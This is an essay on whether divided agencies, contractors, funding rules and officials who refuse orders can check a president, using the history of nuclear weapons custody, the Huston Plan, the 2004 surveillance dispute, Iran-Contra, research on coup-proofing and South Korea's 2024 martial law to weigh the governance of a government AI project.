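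An energy secretary could use the Atomic Energy Act to keep other departments from taking over nuclear weapons work, but would have trouble using it against the president. The act makes the Energy Department responsible for developing nuclear weapons, and it controls weapons designs as "Restricted Data", a category of secret created by statute rather than by presidential order. But the act also gives the president a large role. The department may make weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. The president can direct it to deliver weapons to the Pentagon, or authorise the Pentagon to make its own. If the two departments disagree about whether data on the military use of weapons is safe to publish, the president decides.

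Money is a more practical limit. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation from Congress, and agencies may use an appropriation only for its stated purpose. They can shift money between accounts only if a law allows it. The Pentagon has more freedom than most, because Congress lets it transfer several billion dollars a year to urgent military needs, though not to anything Congress has refused to fund. In 2019 Trump used this authority to put $2.5 billion towards a border wall after Congress had given him much less than he wanted. The Supreme Court let him spend the money while the lawsuits continued, because it doubted that the challengers had a right to sue. A president could probably start an AI project this way, but not pay for tens of billions of dollars of data centres.

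The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 is meant to stop presidents from withholding money that Congress has approved for an agency. But a president who asks Congress to cancel funding can withhold it for 45 days while Congress considers the request. In August 2025 Trump made such a request so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. The Supreme Court let him keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid. If presidents can repeat this every year, an agency that refuses an order can't count on spending all the money Congress approves for it.

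*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the best-known ruling against a president who acted without authority from Congress. During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled 6–3 that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power to do this. In a concurring opinion that later judges have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when Congress has forbidden it, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

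The same reasoning would apply to a president who tried to seize an AI company's model weights. Congress let the Defense Production Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so a seizure would need authority from some other statute. *Youngstown* is less reassuring about whether agencies would resist a president, though, because Sawyer carried out Truman's order and the steel companies, not an agency, sued.

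An agency that wanted to challenge the president in court, as the steel companies did, would face several obstacles. The Justice Department handles nearly all of the government's lawsuits, so the attorney general would usually have to agree to the case. A 1979 executive order requires agencies whose heads serve at the president's pleasure to take their legal disputes to the attorney general before going to court. Judges may also doubt that two departments under the same president are separate parties with a real dispute. They have made exceptions, as in 1974, when the Supreme Court let a special prosecutor enforce a subpoena against Richard Nixon for his White House tapes. But Justice Department regulations protected that prosecutor from being fired without extraordinary cause, and no such rule protects an energy secretary.

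### Laboratories run by contractors

At 16 of the 17 national laboratories, the Energy Department owns the land, buildings and supercomputers, while a contractor, which may be a university, company or consortium, employs the staff. A physicist at Lawrence Livermore, for example, works for a consortium that includes the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel. She isn't a federal employee, so the president can't dismiss her or move her into Schedule Policy/Career. She also has no civil-service appeal if her employer fires her, although federal law forbids contractors to punish whistleblowers.

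The contract gives Washington much of its influence over the laboratory. The department grades each contractor every year, and the grade affects the contractor's fee and sometimes how long it keeps the work. The department also normally has a say in who becomes laboratory director, and it grants the security clearances that weapons scientists need. The University of California had run Los Alamos since 1943, but after a series of security and management failures, the department decided in 2003 to open the contract to competition. A consortium that included the university took over in 2006, then lost the contract to another consortium, which took over in 2018.

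If a laboratory director refused to adapt a model for the protest search, the department could lower the contractor's grade, press it to replace the director, or threaten not to renew the contract. The contractor, which may earn tens of millions of dollars a year in fees, might well give way before its scientists did. Replacing the contractor would take longer, often more than a year, and would not necessarily produce a more compliant workforce, because most of the scientists usually stay on under the new employer.

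### Accountability to voters and obedience to the law

The best argument for this presidential power is that Americans elect the president, but not the NSA's lawyers or Livermore's physicists. If an agency blocks a president's AI policy, the people who voted for that policy can't vote the agency out, and if the policy fails, the president and the agency can blame each other. Alexander Hamilton warned in the *Federalist* essays that dividing executive power tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Roberts made the same point in *Slaughter*, arguing that voters know whom to blame and remove when one person is in charge.

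Agencies also resist presidents who aren't trying to abuse power. Suppose a candidate wins an election after promising to stop the military from using AI to choose targets, and Pentagon officials who like the system then spend four years finding reasons to delay. They would be using the same kind of power that might stop the protest search, but against a policy the public had voted for. Obama met this kind of resistance after promising to close Guantánamo. The protections Katyal wanted for career staff would shelter officials in both cases.

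An agency independent of the president is still subject to politics. The Supreme Court quoted Kagan's observation that agencies insulated from the president tend to become more dependent on Congress. This often means dependence on a few committee members, whom only the voters of their own states or districts can remove, whereas a president has to answer to the whole country.

Defenders of a protected civil service reply that statutes are democratic too. An elected Congress passes them, usually with an elected president's signature, and they remain in force until Congress changes them. Article II requires the president to see that these laws are carried out, and federal employees swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president. An official who refuses to run a search that Congress has prohibited is therefore upholding the voters' earlier decision.

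Some legal scholars go further and argue that protecting civil servants makes presidents more effective. Fisk, Rosenblum and Shaw (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Scholars*, point out that presidents helped create these protections because a professional workforce could get more done. Before the Pendleton Act of 1883, federal jobs commonly went to supporters of the winning party. A president who replaced the government's few experts on frontier models with loyal supporters might gain more control over the staff but be less able to tell whether a model was safe.

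Voters also can't punish a president for something they don't know about. They might never learn of a classified search unless somebody inside the government reported it to Congress or an inspector general, and the president can dismiss many of the people best placed to report it. Elections are a weaker threat in a second term, because the president can't run again.

Much of this disagreement is about who should decide what the law means. The argument from accountability is persuasive if Congress has left the choice to the president, but the duty to obey statutes matters more if Congress has forbidden the action. In the protest search, officials disagree about which of these Congress has done. If every NSA lawyer could act on a personal reading of the law, a few of them could hold up a lawful policy. But if the attorney general's reading always prevails, a president can get almost any action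 approved by choosing the right attorney general. A court could settle the question, but only if someone whose records the government had searched found out and sued.

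## Did rivalry limit presidents in the nuclear weapons programme?

In January 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the American atomic bomb programme from the Army, while the armed forces kept the aircraft that could deliver the bombs. Congress had split the work deliberately and protected the agency's five commissioners from dismissal at will. The atomic programme is therefore the closest precedent for a national AI project divided among agencies. It is also well documented, because many of the once-secret memos are now public.

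### Who held what

The Commission owned all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need, according to the National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952). It also owned the reactors and Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had designed the first bombs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, chaired its General Advisory Committee of scientists appointed by the president.

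The armed forces had the bombers and the war plans. Their Military Liaison Committee could monitor the Commission's decisions and make recommendations but had no final authority, according to the Nuclear Museum. If the committee objected strongly, the Pentagon's civilian leaders could take the matter to the president.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of members of the House and Senate, wrote the atomic energy laws and had great influence over funding. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

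The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 didn't specify who could order the use of a bomb, but it let the president direct the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary". *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, on the history site The President and the Bomb, argues that this gave him that power in practice, because the forces could not use weapons they didn't have. No American official could veto the president's decision. Britain could under a wartime agreement, until the two governments cancelled its veto in 1948.

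### Custody of the bombs

In May 1948 the Army secretary, Kenneth Royall, asked for a formal study of who could authorise an atomic attack. He thought one possibility was for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to do so on their own initiative. Two months later, with Soviet forces blockading Berlin, he and other military leaders went to the White House to ask Harry Truman for custody of the bombs. Their main reasons, according to the National Security Archive's *Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), were that the people who would deliver the bomb should be familiar with it and that one organisation should be in command.

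David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, replied that the bomb was more than just another weapon. His notes, which the National Security Archive published as *Meeting with the President* (1948), show that he also read out the law on transfers. He defended the Commission's custody by promising that it would never obstruct the president, because Truman could order a transfer if he judged that there was an emergency, and the Commission could carry it out effectively.

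Royall complained that spending 98 percent of the atomic budget on weapons made no sense if nobody was going to use them. His argument probably didn't reassure Truman, who told the group that the bomb "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people" and that he intended to keep the responsibility for using it. Three days later, Truman announced that custody of the weapons would stay with civilians (Truman Library, 1948). In September the National Security Council made it formal policy that the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons.

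The Commission was a required agency in 1948 because it held all the bombs. But the law obliged it to hand them over whenever the president gave the order, so it could not legally refuse him. Its custody was a check on the generals and strengthened Truman's control over them.

When Truman changed his mind, the Commission could not keep its weapons. In April 1951, during the Korean War, he authorised the transfer of a small number of complete bombs to the military on Guam. According to the history blog Nuclear Secrecy, he did not consult the Commission first. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, saw the transfer as the end of the Commission's civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve. The military never had more than nine complete bombs while Truman was president.

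Dwight Eisenhower transferred most of the remaining nuclear weapons to the armed forces. The acting heads of the State and Defense Departments recommended taking completed weapons out of the Atomic Energy Commission's custody in the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1953). The following month, Eisenhower sent the armed forces enough nuclear cores to match their existing bomb casings. In 1955 the Commission objected to giving up hydrogen bombs, and Eisenhower let it keep custody of some of them, depending on their explosive power. A year later the Commission agreed to let military officers act as its custodians.

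By 1961 the Commission controlled less than 10 percent of the stockpile, according to a summary of the Commission's own history of the dispute. Belk, a White House aide, forwarded the summary to President Kennedy's national security adviser. He thought the Commission still wanted custody and had argued its case badly (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*).

The presidency also lost a safeguard against unauthorised use by the military. Under Truman, a general who wanted to start an atomic war would have had to get the bombs from a civilian agency. By the end of the 1950s commanders had complete weapons on their bases, and Eisenhower had authorised some of them in advance to use the weapons in certain emergencies. The President and the Bomb attributes the change in custody mainly to new bombs whose sealed cores could not be stored separately, and to the fear of a sudden Soviet attack. The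 decision to use nuclear weapons was still legally the president's, and later presidents looked for other ways to prevent unauthorised use.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to ignite heavier forms of hydrogen, and might be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

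On October 30 the General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. None of the eight scientists present supported such an effort, although they thought it had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge.

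The five commissioners were divided. In Lilienthal's (1949) memorandum to Truman, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, he and two colleagues, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, recommended against building the weapon at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control, then go ahead if that failed and the Pentagon agreed. According to the memorandum, the Commission ordinarily decided such matters itself after consulting the Pentagon, but was referring this one to the president because the consequences were so large. All five commissioners accepted that the decision was the president's, so the agency with the best claim to a veto did not try to use one.

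Truman gave the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. Their staff did most of the early work. According to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Commission, the military had full access to the Commission's technical information but told the Commission almost nothing about how useful the new weapon would be in a war.

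Paul Fine, who worked for the Commission, tried to answer that question himself. He calculated that unless hydrogen bombs were very large, they would destroy little more territory than atomic bombs made with the same materials and facilities. The Pentagon replied mostly with general arguments. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The United States Military Position with Respect to the Development of the Thermonuclear Weapon* (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have such a bomb if the United States did not.

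In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs wrote a critique of the report by Oppenheimer's committee of scientific advisers. Lilienthal wanted to show the committee the critique, but Truman considered it confidential advice, so the advisers had no chance to answer it. Half a century later the CIA shut out the Energy Department's specialists in much the same way over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

The Joint Committee had much better access. Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, had already sent Truman a 5,000-word letter in favour of the bomb, and Dean often spoke by phone with the committee's senior aide. At a closed hearing in January, the committee heard the military's case from General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A week later its members questioned the commissioners and learned that three of the five had opposed the project in November. Pike and Smyth would no longer say where they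 stood. The committee then began drafting a recommendation to Truman.

Truman's special committee on the hydrogen bomb met on January 31, 1950. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that nobody had examined why the country depended so heavily on weapons of mass destruction. Secretary of State Dean Acheson disagreed with little of this, but thought that pressure from Congress made it impossible to wait. The two men and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson then took the committee's recommendation to the White House, where the meeting lasted about ten minutes. Truman told them that Soviet behaviour left him no choice but to go ahead. He added that a quiet review might have been possible if a senator had not mentioned the weapon on television.

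Hewlett and Duncan think that by then only one decision was possible. If so, Congress limited Truman more than the Commission did, by making it hard for him to refuse or postpone a new weapon. But he may have wanted to build it anyway, and there is no sign that he was about to refuse. He may have mentioned the senator partly to lessen Lilienthal's disappointment.

The General Advisory Committee could only advise Truman, but he needed the Commission to build the bomb, because no other part of the government had the materials or the laboratory. The Commission's majority used that position only to argue against the project. Their opposition gained three months of discussion, which Lilienthal thought would not have happened if the Commission had supported the project in November. Smyth told the Joint Committee that work at Los Alamos had not fallen seriously behind in the meantime.

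The commissioners lost the argument, and the project could also have lost its scientists. The commissioners had warned in their memorandum that an all-out programme needed the scientific community's support, and some physicists stayed away on moral grounds. But nobody organised a refusal, and on the day of Truman's decision the Commission told Los Alamos to begin without waiting for formal approval.

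The Commission also came out of the dispute with less authority. Truman ordered it to find out whether the bomb was feasible, but required it to decide the scale and speed of the work jointly with the Pentagon. Two days later Robert LeBaron, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, insisted that the Pentagon have a decisive role. Pike, now the Commission's acting chairman, asked him whether the military had formally established a need for the weapon. LeBaron said it had not, because it was waiting for a cost analysis. News that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, had been a Soviet spy soon gave Johnson a reason to ask for an "all-out program", and the special committee had to take up the question again.

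Acheson's draft also called for a wider study of American strategy, but left the Commission's chairman out of it. One reason was that the Commission had to keep the Joint Committee informed, which would make it hard for the president to keep the discussions confidential. A close tie to Congress may help an agency expose a president's plans, but it also gives the president a reason to exclude that agency from the discussion.

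### A second laboratory at Livermore

The hydrogen bomb now depended on Los Alamos, the country's only nuclear weapons laboratory. In February 1950 its director, Norris Bradbury, told LeBaron's committee how uncertain the project was. The main fuel might need a temperature of about 400 million degrees, hotter than an atomic bomb, and Bradbury warned against continuing if his scientists found no way to reach it. He also planned to keep working on the most promising atomic weapons. The committee members, who had come to listen, did not challenge him and left satisfied. A laboratory with no rival has this kind of influence because nobody outside it can easily say that the work could go faster.

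Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned longest for the hydrogen bomb, thought work on it could go faster and wanted a second laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. The Commission and its scientific advisers resisted. Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) describes how supporters overcame this resistance. Thomas Murray, a commissioner who disagreed with the advisers, flew to Berkeley and persuaded Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large physics laboratory there, that a second weapons laboratory would help. David Griggs, the Air Force's chief scientist, brought Teller onto an Air Force advisory board and introduced him to its chairman.

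The Air Force backed a second laboratory in late 1951, and Teller also took his case to the Joint Committee. In the spring of 1952 Foster, the acting defense secretary, asked the National Security Council's special committee, in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, to consider expanding the work. By the end of March the Commission had concluded that it would have to give way. Lawrence made this easier by offering a site at Livermore, California, where his staff already worked. The Commission settled the dispute itself, under pressure from the Pentagon and Congress, without a ruling from Truman like the one he had made in 1950.

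The Commission was still a required agency because it kept its legal monopoly, but this did not help it much, since the Joint Committee could change the law governing it and influence its budget. The Commission could still decide how to set up the laboratory, and it started small. In June it wrote to Lawrence's laboratory about joining the hydrogen bomb programme, and expected the laboratory to agree with Bradbury on what measurements it would make for Los Alamos (Atomic Energy Commission, 1952). When Livermore opened in September, it had 123 staff and a projected first-year budget of $600,000, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998).

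The new laboratory at Livermore came too late to make much difference to the first hydrogen bomb, because Los Alamos successfully tested a full-scale device in November 1952. The first designs that Livermore tested, in 1953 and 1954, performed so badly that some observers called them fizzles.

There is also little evidence that Los Alamos had been stalling on the hydrogen bomb. In *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, Bethe (1952) denied that progress since Truman's order had been slower than was technically feasible. Bethe was hardly neutral, since he had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war and had doubts about the hydrogen bomb. Foster's opinion is stronger evidence, because he wanted a bigger programme but still conceded that the existing one was a satisfactory response to Truman's directive, given what scientists had known at the time.

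Livermore became more important after the Navy chose it in 1957 to design the warhead for the Polaris missile. By the end of the 1960s, most of the country's strategic warheads were Livermore designs. If Los Alamos was unenthusiastic about a new weapon, an armed service could now ask Livermore, and vice versa. Congress supported the competition, but *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis's thesis on the two laboratories, also describes an informal rule against duplicating work, so the laboratories were only partly interchangeable. One that had already spent years on a warhead might still be hard to replace partway through.

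The armed services probably gained more from this choice than presidents did. A president who wanted a new weapon had a second place to get it, but one who wanted fewer weapons faced two laboratories with allies in Congress and the Pentagon. But neither laboratory could defy an order to stop. Both suspended nuclear tests in November 1958 under Eisenhower's moratorium, which lasted almost three years, although Livermore added a thousand employees during that time.

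### Plutonium and model weights

Truman could use custody to control the military because a bomb can be in only one place. When he sent bombs to Guam, the Commission no longer had them. Materials were also scarce, so the government could make only a limited number of weapons, and the Commission could track them. Reactors that made tritium, a form of hydrogen that the new bomb was expected to need, made less plutonium for atomic bombs, and Fine thought that even making enough tritium for tests might require new reactors costing $150 million.

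The weights of an AI model are easy to copy. An Energy Department laboratory that gave the Pentagon a copy would still have the original, and might never learn that the Pentagon had passed the model to someone else. If the laboratory refused to use its copy for the protest search, someone else could run the search on another copy without the laboratory knowing. A president would also find it hard to take a model back from an agency, because nobody could be sure the agency hadn't kept a copy.

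Compute is a better match for plutonium. Large clusters of AI chips are expensive and hard to hide, and searching millions of people's records would take many chips. If one agency controlled every chip the government could use, its position would resemble the Commission's in 1948. But companies own most of the chips, so no agency has that control.

Presidents also can't supervise an AI model as Truman supervised the bomb. He could reserve every decision to use an atomic weapon for himself because he expected few or no uses. Agencies might run a government model thousands of times a day, so the president would have to let others decide on nearly all of those uses. Even under a rule that only the president may authorise the model's use, officials acting in his name would make the real decisions.

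Truman could order the Commission to deliver a bomb because the government owned the bomb programme and the law gave him that power over a federal agency. A president who wanted to take a frontier model from a company by force would be closer to Truman's position in the steel case, which he lost.

Private ownership also makes it easier for a president to find a willing developer. Teller and his allies needed more than two years after the Soviet test to get a second weapons laboratory to rival Los Alamos, whereas several AI companies already compete to build the best model. If one company stopped work on a new system because of doubts like those the General Advisory Committee had about the hydrogen bomb, its decision would not bind the others. The president might not hear of the doubts, because a company has no duty to raise them with the White House.

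Congress has no single AI committee with the Joint Committee's powers, and none of its committees has the same right to know what the companies are building. Even with that right, Congress might not restrain a president. In 1950 the Joint Committee used what it learned to push for a more powerful weapon, and a committee that feared falling behind China could likewise push for more powerful AI.

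## Have rival security agencies stopped leaders from abusing power?

No one in the debate over the hydrogen bomb thought Truman would break the law by building it. Rival agencies face a harder test when a leader orders something unlawful. In one American case that closely resembles the hypothetical search for protest organisers, the president backed down.

### The Huston Plan

In 1970 Richard Nixon suspected that foreign governments were behind the protests against the Vietnam War. That June he asked the heads of the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency what intelligence they were missing on American radicals. Tom Charles Huston, a White House lawyer, steered the drafting of their report and then recommended its most extreme options. Under his plan, the agencies would monitor Americans' international communications, open their international mail, break into dissenters'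 homes and watch students more closely. Huston warned in his memo that break-ins were "clearly illegal". Nixon approved the plan on July 14.

The fullest account is in the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), from a Senate investigation into the intelligence agencies. J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the FBI since 1924, was the only one of the four agency heads to fight Huston's plan. When Huston's orders reached him in late July, he went to the attorney general, John Mitchell, whom the White House had never consulted. Mitchell agreed with him and told Nixon that the risk of disclosure outweighed any likely benefit. The White House recalled the orders on July 27, four days after Huston sent them.

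Hoover did not object to break-ins on principle. FBI agents had carried them out for years before he banned them in 1966. His colleagues attributed the ban to Senate hearings on wiretapping, better security at the targets, and his age. He had passed the normal retirement age, so his job came up for renewal every year and a scandal could have ended it. He also distrusted the other agencies. Earlier in 1970 he had cut the FBI's formal ties with the CIA because one of its officers would not name an FBI source. The plan would have made him chairman of a permanent joint committee whose other members could easily outvote him.

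Even so, Hoover wrote to Mitchell that the FBI would carry out the plan if Mitchell or the president explicitly approved it. Huston had signed the order, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency joked with his assistant that Nixon and his chief of staff "didn't have the guts" to sign it themselves. Hoover's condition meant that somebody senior had to take responsibility for the plan or drop it.

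Much of the spying went on anyway. The CIA had been opening mail since the 1950s, but the agencies told Nixon in their report that this had stopped, so he approved mail opening without knowing that it was already happening. When he withdrew his approval, the CIA ignored him and kept opening mail until 1973. The NSA kept a watch list of Americans whose international messages it passed to other agencies, and the Church Committee found that the list was longest in 1973. Hoover's own FBI lowered the minimum age of its campus informants. After he died in 1972, FBI agents went back to break-ins, this time against friends and relatives of fugitives from the Weather Underground, a radical group that planted bombs.

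Rivalry had made these programmes harder to discover. Huston told the committee that the agencies hid their work from one another partly because they were intruding on one another's territory. He thought Hoover would have had "an absolute stroke" if he had known about CHAOS, the CIA programme that collected information on American dissenters. Ickes and Hopkins had competed by telling Roosevelt about each other's failures, but these agencies competed in secret, which left the president knowing less.

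A year later Nixon turned to his own staff. In June 1971 newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, had leaked. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that if the FBI would not pursue Ellsberg, the White House would have to. His aides set up a small unit, nicknamed the Plumbers, which burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist that September. The CIA had lent one of the organisers a disguise and a camera.

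The Church Committee found no ties between the Plumbers and the joint intelligence committee that the agencies set up in December 1970, so the unit was not simply the Huston Plan under another name. But Nixon could get a burglary done without Hoover by hiring a few people to work for him. Two of them, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, went on to organise the Watergate break-in, and the Senate's investigation of it brought the Huston Plan to light in 1973. The following year, Nixon's approval of the plan was central to one of the articles of impeachment against him.

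### The March 2004 surveillance dispute

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept international calls and emails to and from the United States without court warrants. The NSA also collected records of Americans' phone and internet communications in bulk. Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful. For the first two years, his certifications relied on the opinions of one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, because the White House let hardly anybody else in the department know about the programme.

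After Yoo left in 2003, Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, reviewed the opinions and concluded that parts of the programme had no adequate legal basis. The worst problem was the bulk collection of internet metadata, the records of who contacted whom. James Comey, who was acting as attorney general while John Ashcroft was in hospital, refused to certify the programme. *IGs Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program*, a statement from Speaker Pelosi's office, quotes Comey's complaint that the earlier legal analysis "entailed ignoring an act of Congress".

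On March 10, 2004, the day before the authorisation expired, two of Bush's senior aides went to Attorney General Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature. He refused and told them that Comey was in charge. The next day Bush renewed the programme with his White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, signing in place of the attorney general, and the NSA continued it. Bush could waive the attorney general's certification because the requirement came from his own orders.

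Comey and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, then prepared to resign. Federal Times' *Declassified* describes several senior officials as close to leaving. Bush was running for re-election that year, and he would have had to explain why the leaders of federal law enforcement had all resigned. He met Comey and Mueller on March 12 and agreed to change the programme.

On March 19 he withdrew the NSA's authority to collect internet metadata in bulk and gave it a week to stop. The NSA stopped on March 26, according to a draft report by its inspector general quoted in emptywheel's *The 2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal* (2013). According to the same passage, the Justice Department and the NSA immediately began work on a new authority for the same collection. The secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance approved one in July, less than four months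 after the NSA stopped. The rest of the programme continued throughout under a new legal opinion.

The refusal therefore did slightly more than delay the president. The NSA resumed collecting metadata, but from then on a judge had to approve the collection and could attach conditions. The public still did not know about the programme when Bush won re-election in November 2004. The *New York Times* revealed the warrantless eavesdropping in December 2005, and Comey described the scene at the hospital to the Senate in 2007.

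A full official account took even longer. In 2008 Congress required a review by the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community (2009), who reported in July 2009. More details of the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) came out only in 2016, after the *New York Times* sued for them.

### Iran-Contra

In October 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency involved in intelligence from spending money to help the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Ronald Reagan wanted them to keep fighting, so his National Security Council (NSC) staff took over supporting them. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff, worked with a retired general to build a private supply network with its own aircraft and airstrip. Saudi Arabia and wealthy Americans paid for much of it. The lawyer for a small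 presidential oversight board advised that the ban did not cover the NSC staff.

In 1985 Reagan began approving secret missile sales to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. George Shultz, the secretary of state, and Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, lost the argument against the sales in January 1986, and the Army then supplied the missiles for the CIA to pass on. Reagan ordered the CIA in writing not to inform Congress.

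In November 1985, John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, learned that the agency had helped with a shipment without the president's formal authorisation, and he demanded a written order. Reagan signed a document retroactively approving the shipment, but his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later tore it up. McMahon's demand was much like Hoover's in 1970, but this time the president was willing to sign.

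The *Report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) calculated that the missile sales made about $16 million in profit, of which about $3.8 million went to the Contras. Poindexter testified that he never told Reagan about this diversion. After press reports, Congress asked about North's activities in 1985 and 1986, and White House officials gave false answers. Shultz and Weinberger also kept the Iranian sales secret from Congress.

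The secret came out abroad. In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the supply planes and captured an American crew member. A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales to Iran a month later.

| | Huston Plan, 1970 | Surveillance dispute, 2004 | Iran-Contra, 1984–86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the White House want? | Mail opening, break-ins and wider surveillance of dissenters | Renewal of warrantless surveillance | Arms for the Contras despite a ban; secret missile sales to Iran |
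| Who refused? | Hoover, unless somebody senior approved in writing; Mitchell backed him | Comey, Goldsmith and Ashcroft | Nobody with control over the operations; two cabinet secretaries argued against the Iranian sales |
| Was there a substitute? | For some of it: the CIA and NSA were already spying on Americans, and White House staff later ran a burglary | Yes, the White House counsel's signature | Yes, NSC staff and a private network |
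| What did outsiders learn? | Nothing until 1973 | Nothing until December 2005 | Little until foreign events exposed it in late 1986 |

Hoover and Comey each got a president to change an order. Neither had a legal veto, but the president feared what would happen if the dispute became public. No department had a similar opportunity with North's operation because the president's own staff ran it, and Congress's ban on the agencies had made that staff more useful.

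### Counterbalancing and coups

Most systematic research on rival security forces deals with armies that threaten their rulers. In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves. They gave important commands to relatives and members of their own tribe or sect. They also built a second army alongside the regular one, and several security agencies to watch the soldiers and one another. The second army had to be loyal, near the capital, and strong enough to fight the few units that plotters could usually recruit, but it did not need to be able to defeat the whole regular army.

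Political scientists call this practice counterbalancing. In *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), Erica De Bruin tested whether it works, using data she had collected on the security forces of 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. She counted presidential guards, militarised police and militias as counterweights if they were outside the regular military's chain of command and close enough to the capital to intervene. She then compared countries and years with different numbers of counterweights, using statistical models to allow for other influences on coups, and traced what the rival forces did during particular attempts.

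De Bruin found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where leaders had counterweights. Members of a presidential guard do not take orders from the army officers leading a plot, and they have good reason to fight back because they can expect to lose pay and status if the army wins. But she also found that creating a new rival force raised the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. Army officers may see the new force as a threat to their budget and standing, and decide to act before it grows. In Ghana, for example, officers resented the well-equipped guard regiment that answered to President Kwame Nkrumah, and in 1966 they overthrew him despite its resistance.

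These two effects can cancel out. In an invented example, a leader faces a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of losing power is 2 percent. If a new guard doubles the chance of an attempt to 8 percent and halves the success rate to 25 percent, the risk is still 2 percent. A guard might therefore make a leader no safer in its first year, but considerably safer once the army gets used to it and attempts become less frequent again.

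None of this measures whether rival forces restrain a leader. Researchers usually define a coup as an illegal attempt by soldiers or officials to remove the sitting executive, which excludes self-coups, in which the executive breaks the law. If a presidential guard defeated a mutiny against a president who had just cancelled an election, De Bruin's statistics would record a failed coup and a successful counterweight, even if the guard had helped him cancel the election. Testing whether divided forces stop leaders as well as protect them requires looking at attempted self-coups.

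### South Korea, December 2024

Late on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it, so he needed to stop them from meeting. But within about two and a half hours, 190 of the 300 members had got into the chamber, some by climbing fences, and they voted unanimously to end martial law. The cabinet lifted it about six hours after Yoon had declared it.

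Several officers later testified that they had received unlawful orders and not carried them out. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the civilian National Intelligence Service, said that Yoon phoned and told him to help the military's Defense Counterintelligence Command with arrests. The head of that command then read him a list of politicians and asked for help finding them. Hong said he thought the list was mad and did nothing about it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, whose unit was at the Assembly, said that his superior told him to drag lawmakers out, but that he held back the troops still on their way. Yoon disputed such testimony and denied ordering arrests.

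Hong's refusal probably mattered more because his agency and the counterintelligence command were separate organisations doing related work. If they had been one agency, its chief might have told him to find the politicians. But there is little sign that Hong refused in order to gain an advantage for his agency. The counterintelligence command was also divided internally. Its lawyers objected to an order to seize computer servers from the election commission, and some of the officers sent to do it stayed away from the building.

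Others obeyed, with soldiers breaking windows to enter the Assembly and police blocking its gates. A Seoul court found in February 2026 that Yoon had sent troops there to paralyse parliament and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

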